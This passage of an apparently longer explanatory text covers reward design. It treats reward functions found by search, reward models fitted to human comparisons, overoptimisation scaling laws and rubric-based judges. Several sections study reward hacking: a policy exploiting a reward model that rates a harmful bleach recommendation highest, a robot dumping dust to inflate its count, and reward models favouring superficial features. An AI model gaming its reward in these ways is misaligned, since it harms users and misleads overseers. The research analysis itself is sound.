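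Booth and colleagues recommend that engineers define the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm that can be tuned. Few rewards in use are separated this way. When engineers call a reward function "designed", they often mean that somebody wrote several, trained agents on them with one algorithm, and kept the one that worked. If the reward was meant to produce clean floors, that intention may explain why they wrote all of the candidates, but they chose this one because of how each performed with that algorithm. An engineer who later copies the reward into a new project inherits the result of that test, usually without a record of the algorithm or the discarded candidates.

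## Reward functions found by search

An engineer who adjusts a reward function by trial and error is searching by hand. A computer can run the same search over thousands of candidates if someone first defines a numerical measure of success. Singh, Lewis and Barto defined the problem that such a search has to solve in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), and later papers call it the optimal reward problem. They took the idea from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but animals also find eating, playing and exploring rewarding, often long before any offspring could result.

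### One search inside another

The search needs a learner, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and an outer objective, which is the score by which it compares the candidates. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward as

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

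Here $A$ is the learner, including its algorithm and settings, $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of rewards it could use, and $P$ gives the probability of each environment $E$. The history $h$ records the learner's whole life in $E$ as it learns from $r$. The outer objective $F$, called fitness, scores that life, for example by the number of meals eaten.

The search runs as a loop:

1. Propose a reward $r$.
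2. Draw an environment at random and put a new learner in it, with value estimates close to zero.
3. Let the learner live out its life, learning only from $r$.
4. Score the whole life with $F$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in other environments and average the scores.
6. Keep $r$ if its average is the best so far, and otherwise discard it.

The learner never receives $F$, and it forgets everything it learned at the end of each life. Singh and colleagues also tried several learning rates and exploration rates for each reward, and scored each reward by its average under the best settings.

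One kind of candidate, the fitness-based reward, translates the outer objective directly. If $F$ counts meals, it gives one number for eating and a lower number for everything else. Because the candidates include this reward, the best of them must score at least as high on average. The experiments tested whether any other reward scores higher.

### Water, boxes and worms

The first experiment used the Hungry Thirsty grid that Booth and colleagues later gave to their experts. The outer objective was again the number of steps without hunger, and thirst again prevented eating. Each life lasted 75,000 steps, with food and water in two randomly chosen corners. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst.

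The winning reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. Drinking earns nothing under the outer objective, but every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The penalty, which is the gap between the first two numbers, worked best at 0.04 and helped only within a narrow range. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they made drinking so attractive that it ate too seldom. The winning reward also avoids the mistake that several of Booth's experts made, because an agent that stands at the water forever collects −0.01 on almost every step and so has a reason to leave and eat.

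The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The researchers compared 54,000 rewards that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes.

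When food appeared only after 10,000 steps, the winning reward was −0.05 for most hungry states but only −0.01 when a box was half open. The agent could not raise its score before the food appeared, but this reward made opening boxes the least bad option, so the agent learned where they were and how to open them. When the food arrived, it immediately began eating at a nearly constant rate. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, whereas agents with the winning reward went back and forth between the two. Switching boxes brought in more food because walking to the other box usually took less time than waiting for one to close, which took ten steps on average.

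*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* adds a third experiment, with a different kind of learner. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other corridors. The bird builds a model of its world and plans with it, but the model takes no account of where the bird has recently looked. The candidate rewards had the form

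$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The second term is 0 for repeating something done one step ago and 0.9 for something last done ten steps ago.

Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5, and a bird with the best reward ate 408.7. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing what the bird had not done recently. The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. The best reward did not correct the model, but it kept the bird moving and made it search the corridors systematically.

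A potential-based shaping bonus could not have kept the bird from getting stuck, because such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that the policy that gets stuck is the best one for eating, as the bird's model calculates it. The reward therefore had to change the problem the bird was solving.

They conclude that no sharp line separates extrinsic motivation, such as hunger, from intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity. Both kinds of reward survive the search because they raise fitness, though they differ in how directly they do so. They still recommend that anyone writing a reward by intuition follow Sutton and Barto's advice to leave out hints about how to reach the goal. However, their results show that an extensive search can find rewards with useful advice built in.

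### What the reward has to make up for

In all three experiments, some other reward achieved the researchers' goal better than rewarding that goal directly. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute this to the learner's limits, such as a short life, poor memory, shallow planning or a wrong model. They argue that a limited agent should often have goals that differ from the designer's, and that its particular limits determine which goals help.

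An invented example makes the dependence visible. A learner lives for 14 days, and each day it either rests or opens a box. The box is empty until day 11 and holds one meal a day after that. The outer objective is the number of meals minus 0.05 for each time the learner opens an empty box, which is wasted effort. There are two candidate rewards:

- Reward A is the outer objective itself: +1 per meal and −0.05 per empty opening.
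- Reward B gives +1 per meal and +0.1 for every opening, whether or not the box is empty.

The learner stores the last reward each action brought and takes the action with the higher one. Both stored rewards start at zero, and the learner rests if they are equal. Every fifth day it tries the box regardless of the stored rewards.

Under reward A, the agent opens the box on day 5, receives −0.05 and goes back to resting. The same thing happens on day 10. Its next trial would be on day 15, but it dies on day 14 without having eaten. Its outer score is −0.1. Under reward B, it receives 0.1 on day 5 and opens the box every day from then on. It wastes six openings and then eats four meals, for an outer score of 4 − 0.3 = 3.7.

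If a planner that knows when the food will arrive replaces the learner, it rests for ten days under reward A and then eats four meals, scoring 4.0. Under reward B, which rewards each opening of the box, it opens the box from the first day and scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

| Agent in the invented example | Outer score under reward A | Outer score under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner by trial and error | −0.1 | 3.7 |
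| Planner that knows when food arrives | 4.0 | 3.5 |

A search would therefore choose B for the learner and A for the planner, although both have the same box and outer objective. B's advantage for the learner shrinks over a longer life. Over 1,000 days, the learner would score 985.9 with A and 989.7 with B, a difference of less than half a percent.

An unlimited agent finds the behaviour that maximises whatever reward it has, so no reward can give it a higher outer score than the outer objective itself. Sorg and colleagues state this as a conjecture, while Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) list it among the known results in *Strong Mitigation*. A different reward function can still achieve the same score. Doubling every reward, for example, would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

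Sorg and colleagues tested the idea by letting the bird see the worm and limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths of 8 and above, it could always plan a route to the worm, and no reward beat the plain one for eating. At depths in between, a bonus for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

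In another test, part of the route to the worm led through a dark room of two squares, which the bird's location sensor couldn't tell apart. This made the bird's model of the room wrong. With a reward only for eating, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The researchers added a feature to the search that measured recent errors in the model, and the best reward gave this feature a weight of −0.963. With that reward, the bird took the long way round. In a second world, a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm, which violated a different assumption in its model. The researchers also tested each world's best reward in the other world, and a version with rounded weights in both.

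| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Optimal or near-optimal agent | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rewards transferred well because the bird trusted a faulty model in both worlds. A bird with an accurate model would see little model error, so the penalty would rarely affect it. Reward B has no such safeguard and rewards the planner for wasting effort. The two worlds are small and closely related, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary. Their last experiment used a standard test problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding the tip's height to the reward helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

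These comparisons leave out the computing time spent on the search. Bratman and colleagues say that a reward weakly mitigates an agent's limits if the agent does better with it than with the outer objective, ignoring the time taken to find it. Strong mitigation requires that an agent that spends part of its computing time looking for a better reward does better than one that spends all of it choosing actions. They built agents that divide their time this way, with one part choosing rewards for the other, and report strong mitigation in small test worlds and in the board game Othello.

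### Ways of searching

An exhaustive search quickly comes to need a lot of computation. In the boxes experiment, testing each of 54,000 rewards over 200 lives of 10,000 steps takes 108 billion steps for a single choice of learning settings. Singh and colleagues, who weren't trying to make the search efficient, also had to restrict the rewards to a few features and a coarse list of values.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which treats each reward as a short computer program and breeds new programs from those that score well. His early results came from one small problem, the Hungry Thirsty grid. When both searches could use only hunger and thirst, his found a better reward than the exhaustive search because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position improved the result slightly. Also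 adding two or four irrelevant variables containing random whole numbers slowed the search only a little.

Other methods calculate which way to adjust a reward instead of testing separate candidates. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed one that improves the reward during the agent's own life. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, worked across many lives. Their reward function is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\eta$. At each step it takes in everything that has happened in the agent's life so far and outputs a number. The agent updates its policy parameters $\theta$ using only these numbers, while the outer objective is the total task reward over its life, $G^{\text{life}}$. The direction in which to change $\eta$ is

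$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[G^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;\nabla_\eta\,\theta\right]$$

The last factor measures how a small change in the reward network would have changed the policy the agent learned. The middle factor measures how that policy change would have changed the probability of the agent's action. Weighting by $G^{\text{life}}$ favours changes that make actions from successful lives more likely. An exact calculation would have to go back through thousands of policy updates, so Zheng and colleagues went back through only a fixed number and used a learned estimate of the return from the rest of the life.

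In one test, an agent had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, then to go straight there. A conventional bonus for rarely visited places kept drawing it away after it found the goal. In another test, the values of two objects swapped every 250 attempts. The learned reward turned negative a few attempts before each swap, which made the agent less committed to its current choice and quicker to adapt. Rewards based only on the current step, rather than the agent's lifetime history, did much worse.

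Zheng and colleagues also gave the learned reward to new agents. It still worked when they reversed the meaning of the movement actions, added diagonal moves, or replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning. Policies transferred from earlier agents performed poorly with the reversed actions, though one kind of transferred policy learned faster than the reward-trained agents when nothing had changed. Booth and colleagues found that a reward's rank under one algorithm barely predicts its rank under another. The two results are compatible, since a reward can help a second algorithm without being the best reward for it. Zheng and colleagues tested the change of algorithm in only one small world.

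Language models can also propose candidates. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and asked it to write reward functions as code. It trained an agent on each one, scored the agent on the task, then gave the model a written summary of the training and asked for improved versions. Across 29 environments, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is the same loop that Singh and colleagues used, but the proposals come from a model trained on human text and code, so they start from what people have written about such tasks. The outer objective in *RDA* is how well behaviour fits an instruction in words. This removes the need for a hand-coded measure of success, but somebody still has to write the instruction and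 decide how to score behaviour against it.

All these methods compare rewards by a score that somebody chose. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, did without one. Their agents move around a flat world, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. An agent with little energy is more likely to die, as is an old one, and an agent with plenty of energy is more likely to have a child. The child starts with a random policy but inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes. That function has two evolving weights, one for food and one for the force of the agent's movements:

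$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of food items eaten at that step and $|a_t|$ is the force of the movement. The weights start close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, which gave 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs almost all the food weights became positive, and most exceeded 4. The researchers expected the movement weights to become negative because moving uses energy, but these weights became slightly negative in only three runs and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, though it may hinder adults that already know how to forage.

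### What the winning reward is for

A reward that wins a search has a selected function, because the search kept it for its effect. In the Hungry Thirsty grid, that effect was more steps without hunger. The winning reward included a thirst penalty of 0.04 because agents trained with that value ate more. The researchers' intentions don't explain the particular numbers, since they wrote down thousands of combinations and did not aim for that penalty.

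The same experiment helps to show that the penalty's purpose is to increase eating, which it does by making the agent drink enough. The search rejected rewards that prevented thirst more effectively, because agents trained on them ate less. Without a record of the rejected candidates, it would be much harder to separate the two effects, and a reader might suppose that the penalty was there to prevent thirst.

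The reward's purpose is also limited to the kind of learner and the range of environments in the search. In the invented example, the search selected Reward B because it helped a short-lived learner discover food that arrived late. If an engineer gives Reward B to the planner and the planner wastes ten openings, the reward still provides the encouragement it was selected for, but the engineer is using it outside the conditions of the search. It would be malfunctioning if it failed to get the original learner to open the box in the original environment, perhaps because of a programming error.

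Much of the rest comes from design, because people choose the outer objective, the learner, the length of its life, the environments and the features that rewards can use. In the worm experiments, the researchers included a measure of recency because they expected it to encourage exploration, and the search then found the weights. For the dark room, Sorg and colleagues had correctly predicted which weights would be positive and which negative, but had no strong expectations about their size. So the feature's purpose came partly from the researchers' intention, while selection determined how strongly the winning reward relied on it.

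People choose the outer objective, and they can choose it badly. If the makers of the cleaning robot used its dust count as the outer objective, a search could settle on a reward that trained the robot to dump dust from its bin and collect it again. That reward would serve its selected function perfectly, since the search kept it for raising the count, but it would not produce the clean floors the makers wanted. A more thorough search would not fix this, and might find such a reward sooner.

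The methods differ in how closely they resemble natural selection. Genetic programming has populations, inheritance and variation. An exhaustive search has none of these, and tests each candidate and keeps the best. In Zheng and colleagues' method, a single network changes gradually, and no complete reward function competes with another. In all three, the final reward has its form because of its effects on the outer objective. On Butlin's account, that may be enough to give the reward a selected function, even without reproduction.

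A simulation that selects agents through birth and death needs no chosen score, but people still design it. Kanagawa and Doya set the costs of living and moving, the rules for birth and death, and the two-part form of the reward. They also tuned the world so that the population would survive. It died out in all ten test runs when they doubled the cost of movement. However, they did not specify that rewards for food should be favoured. Agents rewarded for eating tended to live longer and have more offspring, which inherited that reward. The weight on food in the reward function therefore has a purpose much like that of hunger in an animal.

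Inheritance alone doesn't establish such a purpose. When Kanagawa and Doya shrank the world so that food was plentiful, the food weights stayed small and the movement weights showed no clear trend. They attribute this to weak selection, since agents could eat enough regardless of their rewards. Parents in that world passed their weights to their offspring for many generations, but there is little reason to think any particular movement weight survived because of what it did.

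The purpose of the strongly positive movement weights in the baseline world is less clear. If they spread because they got newborns moving, that is their purpose, and the energy adults waste is a side effect. If they spread only by chance alongside a useful food weight, they have no selected function. A later simulation, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), raises a similar question. Prey commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear, but in some runs they evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey. The paper interprets the reward for seeing other prey as a social one that kept them in groups. Researchers could test whether the positive reward for seeing predators has its own purpose by setting that weight to zero in some lineages and checking whether they leave fewer descendants.

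## Reward models fitted to human judgements

People can often tell which of two results is better even when they can't write a rule for scoring them. Engineers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which result people will prefer. The network scores each result, and another model can train on that score just as the cleaning robot trained on its dust count. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a common way to train language models.

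Like the rewards in the previous section, a reward model is found by search. Singh and colleagues scored each candidate reward by how well an agent did over a lifetime of learning from it. But the search for a reward model's parameters scores them only by how well they predict people's comparisons, and it usually ends before any agent trains on the model.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user asks a language model how to get red wine out of a wool rug. This question is the prompt, $x$. The process has three stages:

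1. The language model writes several answers, and people compare them in pairs and pick the better one.
2. Engineers fit a network that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$.
3. They train the language model, which is now the policy, to write answers with higher scores. A penalty usually limits how far it moves from its starting behaviour.

Engineers can also skip the third stage and use best-of-n sampling, in which the unchanged language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score.

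The second stage needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

If two answers score 3 and 1, the network's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's choice. It is 0.13 if the person picked the answer that scored 3 and 2.13 if they picked the other. Fitting adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss.

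If 88 people out of 100 pick the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\ln(88/12)$, or 1.99. The score difference therefore depends on how consistently people choose, which can misrepresent how strong their preferences are. If half the people strongly prefer a blunt answer and the other half a gentle one, the fitted scores will be equal, even though nobody is indifferent.

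### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Add any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

A network that adds 100 points to every answer about rugs therefore makes the same predictions as one that doesn't, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The extra points don't affect the policy's training, because the policy chooses among answers to a given prompt, but they can mislead anyone who reads the scores as grades. An average of 5 on rug questions and 2 on tax questions doesn't mean that the rug answers are better. Before comparing reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each one's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

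Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable under different kinds of data. They assumed unlimited data, generated exactly as the learning algorithm expects. Apart from the rewards for steps that can never happen, which no data reveal, their results for a single environment include these:

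| Data about the true reward | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Exact return of every complete run | Potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential-based shaping, with the same potential at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything but their order and which are zero |
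| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. If people pick one answer over another 88% of the time, that rate shows how much better it is. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only that it is better. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

A noiseless ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one result to another, which matters when outcomes depend on chance. For example, the same ranking of three results fits scores of 3, 0 and −1 and scores of 3, 2 and −1. A coin flip between the best and worst results averages 1, so it is better than the middle result under the first set of scores and worse under the second. Most of the other kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues examined are enough to find a best policy, as long as the environment stays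 the same.

A change of environment can remove that guarantee. Suppose that brushing a rug leaves it clean half the time and frayed half the time. A reward of 4 for clean and 0 for frayed averages 2, and so does a reward of −4 for clean and 8 for frayed. Someone who learns the reward by watching which actions a person chooses cannot tell these two rewards apart, because the person's choices depend only on the average. On a tougher rug that ends up clean 90% of the time and frayed 10%, the same rewards average 3.6 and −2.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from this kind of data can take any average value in the new environment wherever its probabilities differ from the old one's.

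People compare a tiny share of the answers that a language model could write. The reward model's scores for all the others depend on how it generalises.

### Fitted to predict, installed to judge

On Butlin's account of selection by feedback, the reward model's parameters have a selected function. They persist because they lower the error in predicting the comparisons that people made. The reward model also has a design function, because engineers install it to stand in for people's judgement while another model is trained to get higher scores from it. A reward model can predict those comparisons well and still be a poor substitute for people's judgement during that training.

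Suppose the language model gives one of three answers to the question about the rug. 49% of the time it gives a careful answer, worth 3 points to people. Another 49% of the time it gives a vague answer, worth 1. The remaining 2% of the time it gives a confident, neatly formatted answer that recommends bleach, which would ruin the wool. That answer is worth −1. The reward model scores the careful and vague answers correctly but gives the bleach answer 6. In random pairs of different answers, the reward model still favours the same answer as most people 92.5% of the time. Now use it for best-of-n sampling:

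| Answers sampled | Chance of picking bleach | Average score | Average worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 8% | 3.12 | 2.57 |
| 16 | 28% | 3.83 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 87% | 5.60 | −0.47 |

Picking the highest-scoring of four answers helps, because the reward model scores careful and vague answers correctly. Picking from a hundred does harm, because they probably include a bleach answer, which always scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which the reward rises with true quality across ordinary outputs but is highest for a rare bad one.

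Better accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the bleach answer made up only 0.1% of outputs, the reward model would match the majority's preference on 99.6% of pairs, but picking the answer it scores highest out of 5,000 would return the bleach answer 99% of the time.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's average error on its data is low enough, the trained policy will have low regret, meaning it will fall only slightly short of the best policy under the true reward. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret.

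The example shows how both halves can be true. A reward model ranks bleach above the careful answer only if its error in the gap between their scores exceeds 4 points. That error adds least to the average when it comes entirely from scoring bleach too high. Since bleach makes up 2% of the data, this adds at least 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, so a reward model with an average error below 0.08 cannot rank bleach highest. If bleach makes up 0.1% of the data, the safe level falls to 0.004. An engineer who doesn't know how rare the worst answers are cannot tell how low the average error needs to be.

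Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting behaviour. The usual penalty is a multiple $\lambda$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The policy that maximises the reward $r$ minus this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ raises the share of bleach answers from 2% to 42%. With $\lambda = 2$, the share is 12% and the average worth is 2.05, slightly above the starting value of 1.94. The stronger penalty prevents most of the harm, but it also prevents most of the possible gain.

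A reward model, like any predictor, may fail on cases unlike its training data. But its scores also help determine which answers it scores next, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake. It can exploit such mistakes whether or not the policy internally represents what the reward model favours.

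It is less clear whether the bleach score is a malfunction. It is one if the engineers' intention sets the reward model's purpose, since they wanted a stand-in for human judgement. If selection sets the purpose, the case resembles the robot that heads for a clean rug. The parameters may have persisted because they tracked what people value, or because they tracked the neat formatting that usually accompanied it. The fitting data contained too few bleach answers for this difference to affect which parameters persisted.

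In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that reward models rely on such substitutes. They studied generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same language model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of ability, the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the other kept improving.

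The two differed more in their reasons. In one example, the better reply comforted someone whose presentation had gone badly, but the reward model preferred it for its bullet points. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3-14B for 20% to 40%. Further training that rewarded only correct verdicts made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate on all three benchmarks, but also raised its share of unsound reasons on each, from 40% to 47% on one of them. Training that also rewarded sound reasons lowered that share to 29% and improved accuracy at least as much. So the two purposes can diverge when training rewards only verdicts, but they don't have to.

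One caution is that another model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other models' reasons matched them. A second is that the reasons a reward model writes may not be what produced its verdict.

Other work helps explain why a benchmark can miss these differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to answers from the current policy, so accuracy on other answers may mislead. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), what matters is how faithful the scores are among the best answers. The size of the differences between scores also affects training. A reward model that gave the three rug answers 0.02, 0.01 and 0 could rank them perfectly, but the policy would have little to learn from unless the algorithm rescaled the scores. Scores on the *RewardBench 2* (2025) benchmark strongly predicted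 how well reward models did at best-of-n sampling, but RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models.

### How far optimisation helps

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the benefit of optimisation rises and then falls, an effect they called overoptimisation. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They fitted smaller reward models to those labels, optimised a policy against each, and scored the results with the gold model.

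The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

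Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. Larger policies did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, since it didn't improve the gold score the policy reached at a given KL distance, but this result may depend on the experimental settings.

Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score:

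$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. The real gain is smaller than it appears, but it never becomes a loss. A loss can occur only with a different kind of error, such as large errors concentrated in unusual answers like the bleach answer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

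More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad and colleagues prove that $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ limit the average true gain to roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true values among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give information only about the answers they include, so the policy cannot be expected to do better than the best of those. The recommended KL divergence is around $\log(pM)$, because a smaller one would miss possible gains and a larger one would risk overoptimisation.

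They tested the part of the formula that concerns data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and fitted models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to its choices. For each fitted model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. These peaks grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If they grew exactly in proportion to it, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ law also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true ranking, though the fit was looser.

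An engineer cannot locate the peak this way in practice, because doing so requires the gold scores. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead forecast the gain before any optimisation, using items that several people have rated. For a small KL divergence $K$, the expected gain in human ratings is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

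$A$ measures how closely the reward model's scores correlate with the ratings. $B$ measures whether the gain begins to level off as optimisation favours high-scoring items. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore produce different gains. On ratings of summaries, translations and stories, forecasts using both terms had smaller errors than forecasts using $A$ alone.

These measurements use human ratings, but they cover only gentle optimisation, with a KL divergence of up to 0.10. By the standard formula for best-of-n sampling, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, choosing the better of two answers already gives 0.19. When Choi and colleagues trained a language model, it gained about half of what ideal reweighting would achieve at the same KL divergence, again with a reward model used in place of people. The formulas therefore suggest much more certainty than we have about how far strong optimisation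 can go before people themselves prefer the earlier model.

Engineers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and refit the reward model's parameters, which can correct its errors on the answers that training has made common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated refitting slows overoptimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

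### When a language model applies written criteria

Some rewards mix writing and training. Someone writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model acts as judge and decides which criteria each answer meets. Constitutional AI, an earlier method from the AI company Anthropic, used one set of principles for every task, whereas a rubric usually belongs to a single prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

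$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the criteria for the rug question are "tells the user to blot, not rub" (weight 5), "warns against bleach" (weight 5) and "is clearly organised" (weight 2). A well-organised answer tells the user to blot the stain and then use a cleaner suitable for wool. A strict judge gives it 7/12, or 0.58, because it never mentions bleach. A lenient judge takes "suitable for wool" as an implied warning and gives it 1. Both judges use the same rubric, so the rubric's author has not fully determined the reward.

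The rubric's text still has a large effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, reports that reversing the meaning of rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out criteria did more gradual damage. But how the judge reads the text comes from its earlier training, which may have had nothing to do with this rubric. The text has its purpose by design, whereas the judge's dispositions were selected for other effects. Theories of derived function would still let those dispositions inherit a purpose from the person who set the judge to work.

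A bad answer can therefore score highly because the judge misapplied the rubric or because the rubric left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes in experiments on medical and scientific questions. They trained language models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

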